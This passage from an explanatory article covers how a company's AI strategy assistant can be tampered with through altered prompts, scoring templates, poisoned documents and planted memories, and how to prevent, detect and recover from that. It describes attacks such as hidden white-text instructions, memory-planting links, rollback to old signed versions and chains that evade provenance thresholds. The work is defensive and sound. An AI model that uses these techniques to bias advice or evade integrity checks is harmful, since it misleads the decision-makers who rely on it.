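The lending studies support this objection because loan officers corrected some errors and added knowledge that the AI lacked. But lenders find out which borrowers repay, so an officer can learn from hundreds of results. A company enters few countries and never sees what would have happened in the ones it rejected.

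Using several inputs also protects a decision only if they come from independent sources. Analysts prepared the pump maker's market study, financial forecast and risk assessment with the same assistant, so an altered definition of market size could affect all three. The board might then treat the documents as separate evidence and be reassured by their agreement, even though they share the same error.

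The objection is therefore more convincing for a large acquisition, which many people examine for months, than for routine purchases. A manager who needs a valve supplier by Friday may take the first name on the shortlist without asking anyone.

CodeWall's accounts of the three consultancies and Microsoft's findings on planted preferences include no confirmed case of a business decision changing because someone had tampered with an assistant. The experiments measured study participants' choices, and the Deloitte case involved ordinary errors. To confirm such a case, an investigator would need to show that someone altered the configuration, that the alteration changed the advice, and that the company would otherwise have chosen differently. The last point would be the hardest to establish, because a company makes each decision only once.

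## Preventing tampering and recovering from it

A company can protect its assistant's instructions much as it protects program code, by barring edits to the live version and having the assistant load only text the company has approved. D'Angelo advises teams to check whether prompts, routing rules and retrieval settings are instead stored as ordinary database rows that any program with write access can change.

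### A protected change, step by step

Suppose the pump manufacturer's methods group wants to raise the weight of regulation in its market-entry template from 0.15 to 0.18 and lower the weight of market size from 0.40 to 0.37. An analyst writes the new version in a separate workspace, leaving the live template unchanged, and adds the reason for the change.

A second person then compares the old and new versions. For a template, the reviewer should know what the company has decided about regulation. An engineer without that knowledge could check that the weights still add up to 1, but not whether they are the weights the company wants.

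The next step is a behavioural test. If the weights have changed, a program can apply the new ones to past analyses and list every case where the winner changes, without using a language model. In the earlier example, moving 0.03 of weight cuts country A's lead from 0.30 to 0.15, so the recommendation stays the same. Testing an edit to the system prompt does require the language model, and detecting a small shift takes hundreds of answers.

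Chishti and colleagues recommend setting limits before the test and holding back any release that breaches one. In their example, a programming assistant must have a pass rate above 95 per cent on database code and no security violations. They set the limits in their own trial by intuition, and say that nobody has worked out how to calibrate them. Strategy questions have no pass rate, so the pump maker would have to limit how far recommendations may move before somebody must explain why.

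If the change passes, the company signs it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce from a text's hash (its digital fingerprint) and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If *c* is the approved configuration and *H* the hash function, the signature is

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{secret}}, H(c))$$

When the assistant loads a configuration *c′*, a program computes

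$$\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(c'), s)$$

The check succeeds only if *c′* is identical to *c*. It makes sense to sign the prompt, template, settings and version number as one package, because with separate signatures an intruder could combine this year's prompt with an old template whose signature is still valid.

The model should take no part in the check. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) explains that models process text by probability, so they are unsuited to calculations that must be exact. In its design, a separate gateway rejects prompts with missing or invalid signatures before they reach the model. *A2AS* (2025) describes a related design in which a failed hash check can also trigger a full record of the request for investigators.

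If a check fails, the pump maker's assistant could revert to the last version that passed or stop working. Stopping would let an intruder cause an outage, but staff would notice an outage much sooner than a biased recommendation.

The last part is a log of who proposed, approved and signed each version, and of every load and failed check. The assistant's own account must be able to add entries without being able to change or delete them. To expose later edits, the logging software can include each entry's predecessor in its hash:

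$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here *e*ᵢ is entry *i*. Changing entry 40 changes *h*₄₀ and every code after it, so anyone who kept the latest code somewhere else can detect the edit.

### What a signature stops

This process would keep a direct write to the database, such as the one CodeWall says it could have made to Lilli's prompts, from taking effect. The intruder could still overwrite the text but could not produce a valid signature for the new version, so the assistant would reject it at the next load. But the public key and the checking program have to be out of the intruder's reach. Someone who can replace the public key with their own can sign the altered prompt with the matching private key.

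An authorised insider is harder to stop. The methods group could propose a plausible change that happens to suit one of its members, and the reviewer might agree with it. Requiring a second person's approval forces the insider to deceive or recruit somebody, but this helps only if the software stops authors from approving their own changes and the reviewer reads what they approve.

A thief with the signing key can give any text a valid signature. Companies can make theft harder by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses such modules, real and simulated, to sign the requests that models send to their tools. However, an intruder who controls a program with permission to use the module may still get a signature.

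An intruder may not need the signing key if an older template would serve their purpose, because its signature is still valid. The loading program should therefore refuse any version older than the last one it accepted, unless someone has approved the rollback.

A signature also doesn't show that the approved text is fair or true. If a reviewer approves a misleading market study, it gets the same valid signature as an honest one. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, similarly notes that signed records of a file's origin help a reader judge whether the file is authentic but don't establish that its content is true.

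### Narrow permissions

Signed releases suit text that changes a few times a year. Documents and memory change every day, so protecting them depends more on limiting who can write to them.

CodeWall entered Lilli through a search function that presumably needed to add rows to a search history and do little else. If the function's database account had held only that right, an intruder could have filled the history with junk but could not have rewritten a prompt through the same flaw. The pump maker could likewise give each function a separate account with only the rights it needs. The assistant could then read its instructions, but only the release program could replace them. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) also recommends separating AI systems from a company's core systems and requiring a login at every address.

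Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* argues that security teams should focus on how attackers get write access, because the planted text itself may look normal. An intruder usually has to steal a password or misuse an account first, and ordinary security monitoring can detect that. Vectra AI sells security monitoring, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning fits the three consultancies. This approach doesn't help when the attacker doesn't need to break in, as with a supplier whose proposals go into the knowledge base by design.

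### Documents with a recorded origin

The company can record who wrote each document, where it came from, who approved it and when. RAND's *Data Provenance* describes filters that use such information to keep unvetted documents out of retrieval. In *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, the security non-profit OWASP similarly recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources and auditing the knowledge base regularly.

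Few companies could review every upload properly. The pump maker might instead keep reviewed and unreviewed documents in separate collections and use only the reviewed collection for board papers. Reviewed documents lag behind events, though, so a paper on country B might miss last week's tariff change unless an analyst adds it by hand.

Software can help with some of the reviewing. OWASP gives the example of a job application that uses white text on a white background to instruct the model to recommend the candidate. Tools that extract text without its formatting can expose such instructions before they enter the knowledge base, and would work equally well on a supplier's proposal. Retrieving a fixed number of passages from each side is a better, though imperfect, remedy for studies that are accurate but one-sided.

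Edits and deletions need the same approval as uploads, since removing a report can bias advice as effectively as adding one. NSA and its partners recommend storing each lasting update as a new entry and documenting the change. If someone alters the tariff in the report on country B, the earlier figure is still available for comparison.

### Memory that people can inspect

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can view their memories, delete individual ones or turn the feature off. Microsoft advises people to review saved memories periodically and remove any they don't remember creating. For an important analysis, turning memory off would be simpler, although the team would then have to restate its genuine preferences.

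Signing each note gives limited protection. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an attacker who plants material on a web page. The assistant reads the page and saves a summary as its own note. The signature correctly shows that the assistant wrote the note, but not that the content came from the attacker. In the paper's tests, signatures stopped only one of three families of attack.

Their own system also records which earlier entries influenced each new note and estimates how strongly. If an unbroken chain of strong links leads from a note back to an outside source, the system treats the note as untrusted and refuses to take sensitive actions that rely on it. This stopped all three families of attacks. The main tests used scripted attacks without a live model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but not how reliably it would work in daily use.

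The chain can break if the assistant rewrites the material often enough. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 per cent with each further step, so the weight at step *K* is

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

The fourth step has a weight of about 0.31 and the fifth about 0.22. If the system counts links as strong only above 0.30, it fails to trace the chain to the fifth step. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of that length. A lower threshold would presumably also mark more harmless notes as untrusted.

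The system has a more basic gap for strategic advice because it blocks actions such as payments and sending data out, but still lets the assistant use untrusted notes in ordinary answers. A recommendation to enter country A is an ordinary answer, so a planted note could still influence it. The company would have to exclude untrusted notes from such analyses or show the label to readers.

### Protecting the scoring template

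A template that changes once a year can go through the same signed release as the prompt. The company can also have an ordinary program calculate the totals, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to apply the weights. If every report includes the weights, the definition of each criterion and the version number, a reader can compare them with the approved copy.

Reference figures need more frequent updates. Each could include its source and date, and software could require a second approval whenever a figure changes by more than, say, 10 per cent. That rule would catch the earlier change in country A's sales from $400 million to $350 million, a fall of 12.5 per cent, but an attacker who knew the limit could avoid it by making two smaller changes. The rule would also miss a new definition of market size that did not alter the stored figures.

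### What users can check for themselves

Users without access to the configuration can catch some tampering, for example by checking country B's tariff in the government's published schedule instead of in the company's own report.

Asking the assistant for the opposing case takes little effort. If it recommends country A, the analyst can request the strongest argument for country B, with sources, which may turn up reports that the first search missed. Tampering could affect this answer too, so it is also worth browsing the documents on both countries directly, without the assistant, and noting which ones were added shortly before the analysis.

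Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references are more useful than the explanation, which may not identify the real cause of the recommendation.

An analyst can recompute a weighted score with four criteria in a few minutes. The analyst must take the weights from an approved copy kept outside the assistant, since using the altered weights would only reproduce the altered result. This check would expose altered weights, but it would not detect a false sales figure or a biased score on one of the criteria.

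A separate assistant can provide a useful second opinion if it doesn't share the first one's knowledge base, memory or template. It can't retrieve documents planted in the company's files, but it also lacks the company's sales data. The analyst should therefore give it the question and figures from original sources, rather than the first assistant's summary, which would carry over any bias in the choice of facts.

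Agreement between the two assistants is weak reassurance if both run on the same model, because they may share its ordinary preferences. Disagreement doesn't prove tampering, but it gives the team specific points to investigate. The company would have to provide the second assistant itself, because an employee who enters an acquisition plan into an unapproved public service creates a confidentiality problem.

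All this takes too long to do for every routine purchase. It is best reserved for choices that are expensive, hard to reverse, and close enough that a small bias could decide them.

### Establishing when a change began

After an ordinary break-in, investigators focus on which data the intruder saw or took. Wharton recommends also asking "Was any model behavior altered?" and whether the company needs to validate the assistant's output again. A company can answer these questions only if it can find out which configuration was in use at the time.

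Suppose the pump maker discovers an altered prompt on 10 June. It closes the intruder's route in and checks its dated copies against the approved hash. The 1 March copy matches, but the 15 March copy does not. Until the company can use its logs to narrow down when the prompt changed between those dates, all advice since 1 March is in doubt, more than three months' worth.

The logs may not go back far enough to show the tampering. Microsoft publishes sample searches for links that plant preferences in an assistant's memory. These searches cover a week of email and chat traffic and can extend to 30 days, so a search made in June would not find someone who clicked such a link in March.

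Dating a change in the knowledge base is harder because genuine uploads alter it daily, so the hashes of any two copies differ. The company could check the upload records for documents without an approval. If that fails, it could ask the assistant the same question using old copies of the knowledge base and look for when the answers change. If there are 64 weekly copies and the change stayed in place, each test of the middle remaining copy halves the possible weeks, so six tests identify the right one (2⁶ = 64).

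A single wrong result would send the search into the wrong half. Suppose each test has the 80 per cent power and 5 per cent risk of a false alarm used earlier. If three of the six copies tested contain the change and the errors are independent, the chance that all six results are right is only

$$0.8^3 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.44$$

The company would need more answers per test, or a second test of the copies on either side of the suspected week.

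### Restoring a trusted version

The company should restore the last version with a valid signature and a known approval, a version that may be much older than yesterday's backup. Before doing so, it should save the altered version as evidence and to measure what the change did. Restoring a prompt or template can then take minutes.

The company should withdraw the documents that came from the suspect account or lack an approval, and restore the old text of any that somebody edited. This is better than returning the whole knowledge base to 1 March, which would also remove three months of genuine reports. After these changes, the company must rebuild the search index, which holds its own copies of the passages. Otherwise the assistant might keep retrieving a planted passage after the original file has gone.

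Material derived from the planted documents can remain too. The assistant may have summarised one of them in its memory, or a consultant may have filed a paper that relied on it. A record of which passages and notes went into each new text, like the one Ouyang and Hou propose for memory, would let the company trace this derived material.

### Finding and reassessing the affected advice

The company next has to find the people who received advice from the altered version. Ideally, it would have kept the following for each answer:

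| Record | Use after an incident |
|---|---|
| Question, answer and user | Find who received advice and what it recommended |
| Configuration version | Pick out the answers from the altered version |
| Passages retrieved and notes read | Pick out the answers that used planted material |
| Model name and date | Separate tampering from a supplier's update |
| Scores for each option | Recalculate a ranking without running the model again |

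OWASP recommends detailed logs of retrieval that nobody can alter, mainly so that security staff can notice suspicious behaviour. The same logs would also be useful against tampering that biases strategic advice. Chishti and colleagues propose storing the prompt and model versions with every test result, and a company could also store them with the answers the assistant gives in daily use.

An altered template is the easiest case. If the pump maker kept the scores from 200 analyses, a program can apply the approved weights to all of them in seconds and list those where a different option ranks first. Only those analyses need a closer look, as long as the altered weights did not influence the scores.

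With an altered prompt or planted documents, the company has to put the old question to both the altered and the restored versions many times, using the same model for each. Take the earlier example, in which the assistant recommends country A in 65 per cent of runs with the altered prompt and 40 per cent with the original. If the alteration only ever pushed answers towards A, the share of those recommendations that it caused is

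$$\frac{0.65 - 0.40}{0.65} \approx 0.38$$

The strategy team received one answer, and this calculation cannot show whether it was among the 38 per cent. If the supplier has since withdrawn the old model, the result describes how the alteration affects its replacement, which may react differently.

The company should then reassess the decisions themselves, starting with those it can still change, such as an unsigned contract or the second stage of a factory. The reviewers should be people who took no part in the original analysis, because they are less likely to defend it, and they should use sources other than the assistant. They may well confirm the decision, since a biased assistant can still recommend the better option.

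### Keeping records without creating another leak

The records that make recovery possible are also worth stealing. Wharton describes how a security researcher found three Sears Home Services databases that had neither passwords nor encryption. They held 3.7 million customer chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. Wharton notes that logging every interaction for training or quality purposes made this familiar security mistake more damaging. A strategy assistant's logs would show an intruder which companies the pump maker had considered buying.

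NSA and its partners face a version of this conflict. They recommend, "where feasible", a signed database to which software can only add entries, but acknowledge that an organisation may need to delete old material.

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different lengths of time. Version numbers, hashes and neutral codes for retrieved passages reveal little, so the company can keep them for years. The text of questions and answers is more sensitive. The company could encrypt it, store it under separate permissions and delete it once the decision can no longer be changed. After deletion, the company might still know that an altered version answered 300 questions in April, but not what that version recommended.

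The conflict is harder for a consultancy, because clients may insist that it delete their material. It could print the configuration's version number on each report, as food producers print batch numbers on packages. If the consultancy later discovered that a version had been altered, it could announce the number and clients could search their own files for it. The consultancy would not need to keep the reports, as long as each client kept its own.

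### Official guidance and law

Much official advice on poisoning was written for training data and applies only partly to a strategy assistant. NSA and its partners address organisations that use AI in their daily work, and their document's title refers to data used to "train and operate" AI systems. Their general advice on hashes, access and recorded origin fits a knowledge base well. But they recommend signatures for datasets used in training and in later processes that change a model's parameters, and most of their remedies for poisoning also concern training data.

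One of their rules of thumb is that gradual changes in performance are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to come from an attacker. This could mislead a company that is looking for subtle tampering, because an attacker who wants to influence close decisions has good reason to make a change that looks like drift.

The document creates no legal duty. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote it, announced it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which says that defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review the document. A pump maker outside those groups can also follow the advice.

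OWASP's guidance covers knowledge bases more directly, but it is voluntary too. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security company, the entry on prompt injection now covers instructions that persist in memory or a document collection. The entry on leaked system prompts has been expanded to cover all hidden context. It concerns people reading that material, and OWASP advises operators to assume that they can. Overwriting a prompt is a different problem, which the broadly worded entry on data and model poisoning might cover.

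OWASP bases three-quarters of its risk ranking on a vote of practitioners. Invicti reports that the rest comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases. A configuration change that no company noticed would not be among them, so the incident data is little help in estimating how common such changes are.

OWASP has a separate list for agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises that list's entry on memory and context poisoning, which includes planting false knowledge and biasing an agent's logic through document stores, memory or the text it reads. Of OWASP's entries, this is the closest to biased strategic advice.

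NIST's catalogue of attacks covers both prompt injection and knowledge poisoning. Like NIST's framework for managing AI risks, it is voluntary. NIST also publishes a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which includes reviewing and approving changes to a system's configuration. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53, but a private manufacturer can normally choose whether to. A company that treats its system prompt as configuration could use these controls without waiting for guidance written for AI.

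Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. That wording is broad enough to cover an outsider who rewrites a prompt or plants a document, but the article's examples are mainly manipulated training data or pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention system prompts or knowledge bases. It is also less clear whether the article covers an employee who misuses legitimate access, because it refers to "third parties".

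Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and its requirements had not yet taken effect in October 2026. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and judging the creditworthiness of individuals, but not advice on which country to enter or which supplier to choose. The article would therefore not normally cover the pump maker's assistant, but it could if the company also used the assistant to rank job applicants.

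| Guidance or law | Prompts and knowledge bases | Binding? | Does it cover a strategy assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's lists | Knowledge bases and memory directly; prompts mainly as material that could leak | No | Yes |
| NIST's catalogue of attacks | Both, through prompt injection and knowledge poisoning | No | Yes |
| NSA and partners | General advice fits both; advice on signatures and poisoning mostly concerns training data | No | Yes, if the company chooses to follow it |
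| AI Act, Article 15 | Broad wording could include both; neither is named | Yes, for high-risk systems once it applies | Normally no |

A client that wants stronger protection could use its contract with a consultancy to require signed configurations, the configuration's version number on every report, and prompt notice if the consultancy finds that someone altered a version used to produce the client's advice.
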